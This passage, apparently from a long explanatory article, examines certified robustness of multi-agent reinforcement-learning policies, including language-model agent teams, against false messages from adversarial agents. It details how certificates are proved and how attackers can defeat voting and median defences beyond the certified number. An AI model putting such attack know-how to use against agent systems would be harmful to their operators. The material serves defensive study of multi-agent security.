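# Certified robustness of multi-agent policies above the certified number of adversaries

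## Adversaries, certificates and the certified number

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that act in a shared environment. Its policy is the rule each agent uses to choose its next action from its own observations and the messages it receives from other agents. Engineers usually train such policies by reinforcement learning, in which the agents try out actions, mostly in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts a neural network to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. Agents that exchange messages can often do better than agents that work alone, but an agent that relies on messages will also act on false ones. Since 2022, researchers have published policies with a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that the agents keep acting acceptably as long as no more than a stated number of messages are false.

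That stated number is the certified number. In experiments, a policy often still does well with more false messages than its proof covers. The question here is how far anyone should rely on a policy above the certified number, where no proof applies.

### Agents that look for food

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when somebody tampers with the messages between trained agents. One of its test environments, a simple game called FoodCollector, is a convenient running example. Nine agents of different colours move about a flat map that holds food in the same nine colours, some poison and a large round obstacle in the middle. Each agent's task is to collect only the food of its own colour. It loses half a point at every step while any of that food remains, and another point whenever it touches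 poison. A game lasts 200 steps, so an agent's total cannot fall below −300.

Each agent has six short-range sensors and sees little of the map. The agents do not obstruct each other and interact only through messages. When the red agent passes some blue food, it sends the blue agent eight numbers that give its own position and the distance to the food as measured by its sensors. The blue agent keeps the eight latest messages from the others and feeds them, along with its own observations, into the network that chooses its direction. Sun and colleagues found that agents trained with these messages earned much more reward than agents trained without them.

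In general, each of N agents receives N−1 messages, of which an attacker controls C. An adversary here is an agent or message channel whose output the attacker can set to anything. A false message has the same format as a true one, so the blue agent cannot tell from its form that the food it describes is not there. The crudest attack in these experiments filled a message with random ones and minus ones, the two ends of the permitted range. A more harmful one, an adaptive attack, used a second network that learned which false messages hurt the victim most. Under strong attacks, agents without a defence sometimes did worse than agents that had never used messages. An agent's fallback performance is what it achieves using only its own observations, and an agent that scores below this level would have done better to ignore its messages.

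### What a threat model fixes

The claim that a policy "withstands two adversaries" has a definite meaning only once a threat model specifies what the adversaries may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and treats it as part of the defence. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute, because the defender can always reply that a successful attack was not the sort they had in mind, or trivially false, because a critic can always imagine an attacker who rewrites the agent's code.

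For the food game, Sun and colleagues let the attacker replace up to C of the N−1 messages at every step with any content. The receiver does not know which messages are false, and the attacker may know the receiver's full policy. C must be less than half of N−1, so with nine agents the attacker can replace at most three of the eight messages. Training takes place in a safe environment, and the certificate does not cover an attacker who corrupts training or interferes with the blue agent's own sensors.

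A threat model for teams of language models needs more detail, because there is more that an attacker might be able to see. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) considers a manager agent that splits a task into subtasks, gives each subtask to a group of agents and merges their answers. The attacker wants either any wrong final answer or one particular wrong answer. The agents it controls may return anything and may coordinate. The paper separately varies three kinds of knowledge: whether the attacker can read the honest agents' answers, whether it knows the manager's merging rule, and whether it knows which language model the manager runs on. Two malicious agents out of ten are more dangerous when they can see the other eight answers than when they have to guess them, though C is 2 in both cases.

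For this reason, a count of adversaries is not enough to compare two experiments. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, warns that attack success rates are not directly comparable when the threat models or objectives differ. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that evidence of a mechanism coping with random corruption does not show that it can cope with an attacker who adapts to it. In the food game, a policy that withstands three random messages may still fail against three that a learning algorithm has composed to defeat it.

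### Counting adversaries and measuring disturbances

A certificate is a proof that a stated property of the policy holds against every attack the threat model allows, including attacks nobody has tried. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes certificates from ordinary test results by how they can be refuted. One counterexample inside the certified range refutes a certificate, whereas a single failure cannot refute a reported score under attack, because the score already allows for failures. However, the score covers only the conditions tested.

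The value of a certificate depends on the property it guarantees. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that certificates for image classifiers guarantee a stable output, which need not be correct. In their example, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input earns a certificate everywhere but is useless. Similarly, a agent that ignores its messages cannot be affected by lies, whatever C is, but it never exceeds its fallback performance. A certificate is therefore worth having only if it guarantees performance better than this fallback.

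Sun and colleagues prove a stronger property for the Ablated Message Ensemble, a policy that takes a vote over many small subsets of the messages. If the agent chooses from a fixed list of moves and the vote is decisive enough, honest messages alone could have led it to each move it makes, and its total reward is no lower than the worst the same network would earn on random selections of honest messages. In their setup with nine agents, the theory covers two adversaries.

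This is a count-based certificate. It limits how many messages are false and places no limit on how false they are. The guarantee that Wang and colleagues give for language models is also count-based. Their manager picks the answer that most resembles a large enough share of the others, where resemblance means cosine similarity between numerical representations of the texts (1 is a perfect match). Suppose that at most f of the m agents in a group are malicious, and that every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1−ε to the correct one. The chosen answer then has a similarity to the correct one of more than 1−K²ε, with

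K = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1)).

For ten agents, K² is about 10 when f is 2 and 25 when f is 4, so the honest agents must agree more closely for the same guarantee to hold. When f is 5, the expression under the root is negative and there is no guarantee. Even for small f, the bound is vacuous if the honest agents are often wrong or word correct answers very differently, because ε is then large.

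Size-based certificates limit how much each agent's observation may be disturbed. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) produced one for teams using randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification. The method adds random noise to every agent's observation thousands of times and has each agent take the action it chose most often. It then uses the frequencies to compute a radius within which no disturbance of the observation can change that action. The certificate contains no number of adversaries because all the agents' observations may be disturbed at once.

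*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the technique to language-model agents that try to agree on a number. A malicious agent in this setting may misreport its own number, but only within a fixed distance of its true value.

Neither type of certificate covers every case the other does. If slight noise affects all eight of the blue agent's messages, a size-based certificate can cover it, but a count-based one must treat it as C = 8 and gives no guarantee. The count-based guarantee does hold when seven messages are exact and the eighth reports food on the wrong side of the map, although that error is far larger than any small radius. Sun and colleagues defend the count-based approach on these grounds, since an attacker who swaps one word in a sentence makes a large numerical change that a reader might never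 notice. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) argues instead that assuming a limited number of corrupted channels is too restrictive for complex settings.

Only a count-based certificate has a certified number, the largest C for which the certificate of a given policy holds. This number depends on both the policy and the proof, so a sharper proof could raise it without changing the network's weights.

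### A lower bound and an upper bound

A cautious operator would want to know a policy's worst-case performance, which is its reward under the most damaging attack that the threat model allows. This can rarely be computed, because that would mean searching every possible set of false messages at every step. Certificates give a lower bound on it, and experiments with specific attacks give an upper bound.

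A reward certificate gives a lower bound on worst-case reward. If the proof guarantees 70 points, the policy earns at least 70 under every permitted attack. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) states the same relation for classifiers, whose accuracy cannot fall below the certified figure under any input change within the permitted size. An experiment gives an upper bound on worst-case performance, apart from sampling error, because the worst attack the threat model allows does at least as much harm as the one tested. Measured performance can be much higher than the worst case, and *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) cautions that even good automated attacks may substantially underestimate a model's true error.

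A certificate gives a lower bound on the worst-case reward and an attack gives an upper bound, so together they can sometimes determine it closely. Mu and colleagues report certified reward next to reward under a standard attack that follows the network's gradients towards harmful inputs. For one four-agent team in a game called Switch, both figures were 19.4 at the lowest noise setting, so the worst case was also 19.4, barring a small chance of sampling error. At a higher noise setting, the certified reward was 14.4 and the reward under attack was 19.4, so the worst case was somewhere between the two.

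A gap of that kind may arise because the proof is loose or because the attack is weak. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports measured robustness above certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points, and interprets the margin as a sign that the certificate is conservative. It may well be, but the experimenters used transfer attacks, which they built against a different model and then tried on the one under test. An attack that transfers badly would produce the same gap. The paper also notes that the two percentages have different denominators.

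The lower bound no longer applies when the number of adversaries exceeds the certified number. The following table gives invented figures for a food-collecting policy with a certified number of 2 and a fallback performance of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| C | Certified lower bound | Reward measured in the experiment | What follows for worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 90 (no attacker) | 90 |
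| 1 | 70 | 88 | between 70 and 88 |
| 2 | 70 | 86 | between 70 and 86 |
| 3 | none | 83 | at most 83 |
| 4 | none | 61 | at most 61 |

*Invented figures, for illustration only.*

Measured reward falls by only three points between C = 2 and C = 3, but the worst case becomes much less certain. With two adversaries, the worst-case reward lies within a 16-point range entirely above the fallback of 40, so the agent is right to keep listening whatever the attacker does. With three, the only guaranteed lower bound is the bottom of the scale. The worst-case reward might be 80 or it might be 5, and an attack that missed the weakness would return 83 in either case. Nobody can rule out that the agent would do better by ignoring its messages.

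The policy does not necessarily fail at C = 3. The guarantee stops where its proof no longer applies, and the proof may assume more than it needs to. Sun and colleagues call their condition "sufficient but not necessary". It allows for false messages that all favor the same bad action and sway the decision of every subset they appear in, which real attackers may be unable to arrange. When they tested with three adversaries, one more than their theory covers, the policy still clearly outperformed the undefended ones. In the invented table, the worst case could also be exactly 83.

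Good measurements do not extend the guarantee to more adversaries either. If a hundred further attacks at C = 3 all left the reward at 83 or more, the entry in the last column would still be "at most 83". Those attacks would justify more confidence, depending on how strong and varied they were, but they would not prove that the reward can't fall lower. A bad result is more conclusive. The reward of 61 at C = 4 shows that the worst case with four adversaries is no better than 61, and no later experiment with a weaker attack can raise that bound.

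## How a voting certificate is proved and where it stops

An agent that uses the Ablated Message Ensemble computes a separate answer from each of many small subsets of its messages, then combines the answers into one action. A false message affects only the answers from subsets that contain it, and the certificate depends on counting those subsets. With nine agents and the settings that Sun and colleagues tested, the subsets without false messages are a majority when there are two adversaries but a minority when there are three.

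### Training on small subsets and deciding on all of them

During training, the agent receives untampered messages and ignores most of them. At every step, the algorithm draws k of the N−1 messages at random, and the base policy chooses an action from those k messages and the agent's own history. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to maximise the reward the agent earns while acting on these random subsets. In the food game, k is 2, so the blue agent learns to act on only two of its eight messages.

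After training, the agent runs the same network on every subset of k messages, and the ensemble policy combines the answers. If the agent picks from a fixed list of moves, it makes the most common one. If its action consists of real numbers, such as horizontal and vertical acceleration, it takes the median of each number separately. Eight messages form 28 pairs, so each decision takes 28 passes through a small network instead of one. Training takes no more compute than usual because there is only one network to train. In a very large team, the agent can sample some of the subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

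Sun and colleagues expect this to work because honest messages often overlap in content and so lead to similar actions. The technique comes from image classification. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) blanked out all but k randomly chosen pixels of an image, had a network classify what was left, and took the most common label over many repetitions. When an attacker has altered only a few pixels, most of the blanked images contain none of the altered pixels.

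### Counting the contaminated pairs

A subset is contaminated if at least one of its messages is false, and clean if all of them are honest. Write (n choose k) for the number of ways to pick k things out of n. There are N−1−C honest messages, so

clean subsets = (N−1−C choose k)

contaminated subsets = (N−1 choose k) − (N−1−C choose k).

If two of the eight messages in the food game are false, the six honest messages form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 clean pairs, and the other 13 of the 28 pairs are contaminated.

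| C | Clean pairs | Contaminated pairs | Clean majority (more than 14)? | Votes needed for the vote certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 7 | yes | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | yes | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 | no | 19 |
| 4 | 6 | 22 | no | 23 |
| 5 | 3 | 25 | no | 26 |
| 6 | 1 | 27 | no | 28 |

*Nine agents, eight messages, k = 2.*

The share of contaminated pairs is larger than the share of false messages. One false message among the eight that the blue agent receives contaminates a quarter of the pairs. Three false messages are still a minority, but they contaminate almost two thirds of the pairs.

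The proofs assume that false messages determine the answer from every pair they appear in, which is often too pessimistic. With two adversaries, only one pair consists of two false messages. The other twelve contaminated pairs each include an honest message that might lead the base policy to a sensible answer. But the honest message may make no difference if, for example, the base policy has learned to head for the nearest reported food. A false message that places blue food right beside the agent then determines the answer in all seven of its pairs, whatever the other message contains. The proofs must cover such a policy because they assume nothing about how the base policy turns messages into answers.

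### Why a large enough vote includes an honest pair

For a fixed list of moves, the certificate requires the winning move to have more votes than there are contaminated pairs. Each pair contributes one vote, so at least one of the winner's votes must come from a clean pair. The base policy would therefore have chosen the same move from honest messages alone. With two adversaries there are 13 contaminated pairs, so the winner needs at least 14 votes.

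The agent can check this at every step from the vote count and an assumed value of C, without knowing which messages are false. Whether the check succeeds depends on how well the honest messages agree. An attacker who controls 13 answers can give them all to a move that no clean pair supports, so the 14 votes are certain only if 14 of the 15 clean pairs lead to the same move. With one adversary, 8 of the 21 clean pairs are enough.

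Sun and colleagues describe the condition as easy to satisfy when C is much smaller than N. This is true for a team of 101 agents with two adversaries, where 198 of the 4,950 votes suffice. In the nine-agent game with two adversaries, the clean pairs have to be almost unanimous. With three adversaries, the winner needs 19 votes and there are only ten clean pairs, so even complete agreement among them cannot guarantee the certificate. Some decisions may still reach 19 votes if contaminated pairs give the same answer as clean ones, but the attacker can prevent that.

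The certificate guarantees that at least one clean pair leads to the agent's action, but that action may differ from the one the agent would have taken without an attack. Suppose that 13 of the clean pairs lead to north and two lead to west, and that the attacker steers all 13 contaminated pairs to west. West wins by 15 votes to 13, the check succeeds, and the agent goes west. Without the attack, the 13 contaminated pairs might also have led to north, which would then have won by 26 votes to 2. The certificate still holds because two clean pairs led to west.

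Levine and Feizi guarantee more, namely that the label stays the same. If an image has d pixels and the attacker changes at most ρ of them, the vote share of any label can change by at most

Δ = 1 − (d−ρ choose k) / (d choose k),

which is the share of contaminated subsets. A label whose share exceeds one half by more than Δ therefore wins with or without the attack. For images of 784 pixels with k = 45 and eight altered pixels, Δ is about 38%, so the leading label needs about 88% of the vote. By the same standard, a move in the food game with two adversaries would need more than 14 + 13 = 27 votes, which means all 28. Sun and colleagues can certify a decision with half as many votes because they promise less. In a game where several moves are often equally good, that may be a sensible exchange.

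An image has far too many pixel subsets to try them all, so Levine and Feizi sample them, which gives their guarantee a small chance of error. Sun and colleagues point out that this chance accumulates over a long sequence of decisions. If failures were independent, a guarantee that held with 99.9% probability at each step would hold throughout a 200-step game with only 82% probability. Running the network on all 28 pairs avoids this problem because it requires no sampling.

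### Why the median stays within the honest range

If the agent's actions are real numbers, the 28 answers will rarely coincide, so a vote is of little use. The median offers a different protection against false answers. It stays within the range of the clean answers whenever more than half of all the answers are clean. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with five numbers, three of them known. Wherever the other two lie, the median of all five is between the smallest and the largest of the known three. In general, if the median were higher than every clean number, more than half of all the numbers would lie below it, which is impossible by the definition of a median. The argument for the lower end is the same.

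Agents in this version of the food game choose accelerations between −0.01 (full left) and 0.01 (full right). Suppose every clean pair gives an acceleration between 0.004 and 0.008, and the attacker wants the blue agent to accelerate left as hard as it can. Two adversaries can set 13 of the 28 answers to −0.01. The median of the 28 answers is the midpoint between the 14th and 15th smallest, which are now the two smallest clean answers, so the attacker can pull the agent only to the low end of the clean range. Three adversaries can set 18 answers to −0.01, including the 14th and 15th. The agent then accelerates left at full strength, even though five of its eight messages are honest.

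The median certificate therefore covers at most two adversaries. Even an exact tie of 14 clean and 14 contaminated pairs would not be enough, since the attacker could then set the 14th number. Unlike the vote certificate, the median certificate depends only on N, C and k, so it needs no check during the game and holds however much the honest messages disagree.

When the clean pairs disagree, the guarantee may be of little use. The action lies within the range of their answers, but it may not be one that any of them suggested. If some pairs suggest driving at 40 miles per hour and others at 50, then 45 is probably safe, as Sun and colleagues argue. But if some would steer the blue agent round the left side of the obstacle in the middle of the map and others round the right, an action in between could take it straight into the obstacle. Because the components are combined separately, the range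 can also include not accelerating at all when some clean pairs favour accelerating east and the others north. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an action within the range may be unsafe in extreme cases.

### From single actions to total reward

A guarantee for each action does not immediately give one for a whole game, because an early move changes the situations the agent meets later. For agents that choose from a fixed list of moves, Sun and colleagues close this gap by comparing the attacked agent with its own base policy. When the vote certificate holds, the attacked agent's first move is one the base policy could have made without an attack, if the random draw had picked the right honest pair. That move leads to a position the base policy could also have reached, so the same reasoning applies to every later move. The base policy could therefore have played the entire attacked game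 on honest messages, so the attacked agent's reward is no lower than the base policy's worst unattacked reward. This reasoning assumes that the other agents' policies stay fixed.

The vote check must succeed at every step, so a single failure in 200 steps removes the guarantee for the total. Sun and colleagues also list the clean majority as a condition. *Certifiably Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Communication*, an earlier workshop version of the work by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, requires only the vote check, and the proof uses nothing else. The clean majority still matters in practice, because without it an attacker with full control of the contaminated answers can always make the check fail.

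The resulting floor may be very low because it is a minimum over every possible sequence of random draws (about 10^289, with 28 possible pairs at each of 200 steps) and over every starting layout, including those where the food is far away. If the base policy usually scores −30 but scores −120 when it keeps drawing unhelpful pairs, the guarantee is −120 at best, which may be below the agent's fallback performance. The proof does support a somewhat finer guarantee, in which the floor is the worst unattacked score from the same starting layout.

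Sun and colleagues suggest estimating the floor by running the base policy during training. The lowest score in a few thousand games will almost certainly be higher than the true minimum, so it is an estimate and not a proved bound. On the poster for the workshop paper, Sun and colleagues summarise the result as an attacked reward approximately equal to the natural reward, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem supports.

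For continuous actions the attacked agent may do things that the base policy would never do, so the comparison between games no longer works. The guarantee subtracts an allowance instead:

attacked value ≥ V − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

Here V is the total reward the base policy can expect without an attack, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number below 1. V_max is the largest absolute value such a total can have under any policy. ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range. ε_P is the largest difference between two such actions in their next-state probabilities, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all possible next states. It ranges from 0 (the same probabilities) to 2 (no next state in common).

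The formula adds up the losses the attacker can cause at each step. Choosing a different action within the honest range loses at most ε_R immediately and at most γ V_max ε_P through a worse position afterwards. Discounting these losses and summing them over all future steps gives the division by 1 − γ.

ε_P compares probabilities and ignores distance, so two next positions that are very close together count as completely different. Sun and colleagues interpret the allowance as small when the environment responds smoothly and the honest messages agree well, but smoothness in the ordinary sense does not guarantee a small ε_P. With γ at 0.99, an ε_P of just 0.02 subtracts almost twice V_max, which puts the floor close to or below the worst total that any policy could earn. In a simulator where the acceleration determines the next position exactly, ε_P is 2 whenever two honest answers differ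 at all, so the floor is meaningless. For continuous control of that kind, the useful guarantee is the one about individual actions.

### What smaller subsets cost

The certified number depends on k, which the designer chooses before training. For nine agents, the median certificate works out as follows.

| k | Number of subsets | Share that contain any given message | Certified number | Clean subsets at that number |
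|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 3 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 28 | 25% | 2 | 15 of 28 |
| 3 | 56 | 37.5% | 1 | 35 of 56 |
| 4 | 70 | 50% | 0 | 70 of 70 |

With k = 1, each answer depends on one message, so the clean answers are a majority whenever the honest messages are. This extends the certificate to three adversaries and makes the vote condition easier to meet. Against two adversaries, three matching answers from the six honest messages are enough, whereas k = 2 requires 14 of the 15 clean pairs to agree. With k = 8, the only subset contains all the messages, which gives the ordinary policy without a defence.

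In a large team, the share of k-message subsets that are clean is roughly (1 − c)^k, where c is the fraction of messages that are false. This share exceeds one half when c is less than 1 − 2^(−1/k), so the certificate tolerates up to 50% false messages for k = 1, about 29% for k = 2 and about 13% for k = 5.

In the abstract of their conference paper, Sun and colleagues present a defence against any C below half of the N−1 messages. The method can achieve this with k = 1, but their main experiments use k = 2, which certifies fewer adversaries, so the abstract's range overstates the certificate for the policies they test. In the food game, which has nine agents, the abstract's range goes up to three adversaries and the tested policy's certificate up to two. In their other main test, ten distributors manage stocks of three products and tell each other what customers have asked for. There the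 abstract's range goes up to four, while k = 2 again certifies two. With 101 agents, the figures would be 49 and 29.

Sun and colleagues recommend the largest k that still gives a clean majority for the expected number of adversaries, because a base policy that sees more messages can do better when nobody attacks. Levine and Feizi found the same trade-off with images of handwritten digits. Their classifier was right about 32% of the time when it kept five pixels and about 97% with 45.

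How much accuracy is lost with a small k depends on whether the messages repeat each other. The distributors all sell to customers with the same underlying preferences, so each report is another sample of the same demand. If the samples are independent and equally reliable, a distributor that averages its own figures with one report halves the variance of its estimate. Using two reports reduces the variance to a third, and using all nine reduces it to a tenth. A small k loses some of this accuracy, but taking the median over all the subsets recovers part of it.

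In the food game, if only the red agent has seen the blue food, its message is in only seven of the 28 pairs. Those seven votes may win if the other 21 are scattered over many moves, but the certificate requires eight against even one adversary. Taking the median doesn't help, because seven answers out of 28 cannot move it outside the range of the other 21. Any message, true or false, appears in a share k/(N−1) of the subsets, so a k large enough to let a single honest agent decide the outcome would also let a single lying one decide it.

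An independent test suggests that this loss of performance can be severe. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests the Ablated Message Ensemble on three tasks with five agents each, including a version of the food game. It describes the ensemble's performance without attacks as bad enough to drag down its overall results, and attributes this to the loss of exclusive information. One task depends almost entirely on such information, since each agent knows where its own treasure is but must rely on the others to collect it. Small teams also leave little choice of k, since with five agents there are four messages, and only k = 1 gives a clean majority against one adversary. Yu and colleagues were presenting a competing method, which weights each message by its estimated reliability, and they chose tasks in which communication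 is critical. Their result therefore applies more to tasks of that kind than to the distributors' problem, where the reports largely duplicate each other.

Sun and colleagues propose to ease the trade-off by removing suspicious messages before the vote. With 30 agents and three adversaries, the largest k with a clean majority is 5. If a filter removes one false message, two remain among 28 messages and k can rise to 8. Their filter runs a k = 1 policy on each message separately and measures how far the resulting action is from the median. In a test with two hacked and six honest agents, the hacked agents' messages produced clearly larger deviations on average over twenty games.

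No proof covers the filter, however, and it could remove an honest message by mistake. Three false messages would then remain among 28, and at k = 8 only about 35% of the subsets would be clean. This mistake is likely in the food game. When only the red agent has seen the blue food, its message leads to a different action from all the others, which is the sign the filter uses to detect false messages.

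## What can be proved above the certified number

For the nine-agent food game, Sun and colleagues prove a certificate that covers two false messages with k = 2 and three with k = 1. No method can extend it to four, because four honest and four false messages may fit the facts equally well. The information limit of a problem is the largest number of adversaries for which some method can give the guarantee. For eight messages that all carry the same information, the limit is three.

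### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose that each of the eight senders tells the blue agent only whether its food is to the left or to the right, that every honest sender knows the answer, and that the agent has no other evidence. If four senders say left and four say right, either the food is on the left and the four who say right are lying, or it is on the right and the other four are lying. The agent receives the same eight messages in both cases, so any fixed rule sends it the same way in both and is wrong in one. Choosing at random can't guarantee better than even odds. If the agent goes left with probability p, it is right with probability p when the food is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right, and the smaller of these is at most one half.

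With three adversaries, at least five messages are honest, so the true direction is the one with five or more messages. A majority count finds it every time, and the k = 1 policy can learn to do this for messages this simple.

The argument depends on the messages being interchangeable. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proved a more general version for machines with linear dynamics. An attacker fully controls up to s of the machine's sensors, and the operator wants to recover the machine's state, such as its position and speed, from the readings. The operator can always do this if and only if the readings would still determine the state after any 2s sensors were removed.

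The factor of two comes from a pair of worlds like those above. Suppose that states A and B would produce the same readings on all but 2s sensors, and that those 2s sensors are split into two halves. If the true state is A, an attacker who controls the first half can make it show the readings for B, while the second half still shows the readings for A. If the true state is B, an attacker who controls the second half can make it show the readings for A. The operator sees the same readings in both cases, so they cannot tell A from B. When half the sensors or more are under attack, the condition would require the operator to work out the state with no sensors. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) gives the same limit.

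Under this condition, the limit falls as a task requires more sources. If any r of eight sensors are enough to determine the state, and fewer are not, then 2s can be at most 8 − r. The limit is three when the task requires one or two sensors, two when it requires three or four, and zero when it requires seven or eight. Shoukry and Tabuada assume that the honest readings are exact and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout, which lets the operator combine readings over time. In the food game, however, the attacker may pick different messages at every step.

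Messages in the food game are often not interchangeable. When only the red agent has seen the blue food, the blue agent cannot tell an honest report from a lie, so even one adversary rules out any guarantee that the blue agent will find the food. This does not contradict the certificate for two adversaries, because the two honest messages behind a certified move may contain nothing useful. The information limit therefore depends on the guarantee as well as on the number of agents.

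For the guarantee that Sun and colleagues prove, with k = 2, three adversaries exceed the certified number but not the information limit, so a designer who expects three can retrain with k = 1. Six adversaries exceed both. Retraining cannot help in that case, so the designer needs either evidence from outside the messages or a weaker guarantee.

### A failure with three false messages

A constructed example shows that no proof can extend the k = 2 certificate to three adversaries for every base policy. Suppose that each message contains a suggested acceleration, which is 0.006 (to the right) in the five honest messages and −0.01 (full left) in the three false ones. The base policy takes the smaller of the two suggestions in its pair, so any pair with a false message gives −0.01. Of the 28 pairs, 18 contain a false message, so the median is also −0.01, even though the five honest messages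 agree exactly.

Training on honest messages would not necessarily expose this flaw, because when those messages agree, a base policy earns the same reward whether it takes the smaller suggestion, the larger one or the average. Under attack, the rewards for these choices differ greatly.

| C | Takes the smaller suggestion | Averages the two | Uses its own sensors to pick the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
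| 2 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 3 | −0.010 | −0.002 | 0.006 |
| 4 | −0.010 | −0.002 | 0.006 |
| 5 | −0.010 | −0.002 | 0.006 |
| 6 | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

*Median acceleration over all 28 pairs for three invented base policies. Honest messages suggest 0.006 and false ones −0.010.*

The averaging policy also leaves the honest range at C = 3, but it drifts slowly to the left, whereas the first policy moves left at full strength. The policy in the last column needs only enough evidence of its own to identify the true message in any pair that contains one. At C = 5, only ten pairs consist entirely of false messages, so the other 18 keep the median at 0.006. This policy withstands more adversaries than the information limit of three because that limit assumes an agent has no evidence except the messages.

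Without such evidence, no base policy makes k = 2 work. Suppose the base policy considers only the contents of its two messages and treats all senders alike. With five messages of one kind and three of another, 15 of the 28 pairs contain one of each. These 15 pairs all produce the same output, and since they are a majority, the ensemble policy adopts it. If the five honest senders instead say what the three liars said, and the liars say what the honest senders said, the mixed pairs have the same contents and the ensemble policy acts the same way. When the two kinds of message call for different actions, it is therefore wrong in at least one of the two cases. The agent could have avoided this by counting the messages of each kind, but the vote over pairs does not use those counts.

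A sharper proof therefore cannot raise the certified number above two for base policies of this kind. A given trained network may still not fail at C = 3. A real base policy also receives its own observations and history, which may resolve many conflicts between messages. The attacker has to find messages that control the mixed pairs, and such messages may not exist in the situations the agent meets. Even where the action leaves the honest range, a drift of −0.002 for a few steps may reduce the reward only slightly.

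### Certifying one step at a time

Above the certified number, the vote check can still succeed at individual steps for a fixed list of moves. It needs 19 of the 28 votes at C = 3 and all 28 at C = 6, where only one clean pair is left. With seven adversaries no clean pair is left, so the check cannot succeed.

A success at C = 6 is consistent with the information limit, because the limit rules out a guarantee made in advance against every attack, and the vote check gives a guarantee only once the votes are in. Any attacker who can steer one contaminated pair can prevent a unanimous vote. If the vote is unanimous anyway, the honest pair voted for the chosen move, so honest messages support it. However, if the agent assumes three adversaries and there are four, a move with 19 votes might have no honest support.

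For cases where the check fails, Sun and colleagues suggest training several base policies and switching to one with a larger k when the winning vote is small. This may help when the vote is small because honest senders have different information. But an attacker can also cause a small winning vote. With a larger k, each false message appears in a larger share of the subsets, so the attacker may benefit from triggering the switch.

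A more cautious rule would have the agent follow the vote when the check succeeds and use only its own observations when it fails. Every move would then come either from honest messages or from the agent's own policy. This does not guarantee the reward of either policy over a whole game, because the attacker can influence when the agent switches. If the messages lead round the left side of the obstacle and the agent's own policy leads round the right, an attacker who makes the check fail at every second step could keep the agent going back and forth. The agent can avoid this by ignoring the messages permanently after the first failure. It then gets the reward it has already earned, plus what its own policy can earn from its current position.

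### Ignoring the messages

Ignoring all messages guarantees the fallback performance at any C, but only if the designer trains a separate policy without messages, because a network that has learned to rely on eight messages may behave badly when it receives none. Lying must also be the only way adversaries can do harm. This is true in the food game, but a hostile robot in a warehouse could block an aisle, which ignoring its messages would not prevent.

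Whether to accept the fallback depends on how likely C is to exceed the certified number. In the invented example with a certified number of two, the certificate guaranteed a reward of 70 and the fallback was 40. Suppose an operator puts the probability of more than two adversaries at q, and reward could then fall to zero. Listening guarantees an average reward of 70(1 − q), which is more than 40 if q is below about 43%. An operator who thinks the attack could remove only part of the reward would tolerate a higher q, though no certificate supports that belief.

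### Drawing a few pairs at random

If the agent draws only D of the 28 pairs at random at each step, the median stays within the honest range when more than half of the drawn pairs are clean. The probability of this is

the sum over all j greater than D/2 of (clean choose j) × (contaminated choose D − j) / (28 choose D),

where there are 15 clean and 13 contaminated pairs at C = 2, and 10 clean and 18 contaminated at C = 3. Sun and colleagues state the result only for values of k that give a clean majority, which excludes C = 3, but the same count is valid there.

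| Pairs drawn (D) | Chance of a clean majority at C = 2 | Chance of a clean majority at C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 36% |
| 5 | 57% | 23% |
| 15 | 66% | 4% |
| 28 | 100% | 0% |

A larger sample is more likely to have the same majority as the full set of pairs. Drawing more pairs therefore strengthens the guarantee at C = 2, where most pairs are clean, but makes the agent more likely to follow the attacker at C = 3, where most are contaminated. At C = 3, the chance of a clean majority in the sample is zero from D = 20 onwards, because it would require at least 11 clean pairs and there are only ten.

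At C = 3, drawing a single pair therefore gives an agent the best odds at each step. It would act on honest messages at 36% of steps, or about 71 of the 200 steps in a game. This could help in a game where a good step makes progress and a bad one only wastes time, but it helps very little where one bad step is fatal, because the chance that all 200 draws are clean is about 1 in 10^89. These odds also depend on the attacker being unable to predict the draws. If it can choose which three messages to falsify after it learns which pair the agent will use, it controls every step.

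For a fixed list of moves, Sun and colleagues give a second formula, which takes the number of votes for the winning move and returns a probability that a clean pair supports it. An agent should not apply this formula to a vote it has just counted, because the formula treats the winner's vote count as fixed before the draw, when the draw determines it. Suppose there are three adversaries, and the agent draws five pairs that all vote for west. The formula gives 91%, which is the chance that five random pairs include at least one clean one. But if the ten clean pairs all lead to north and the attacker steers the other 18 to west, then five votes for west can only have come from contaminated pairs, and about 97% of all unanimous votes are for west.

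### Keeping several answers open

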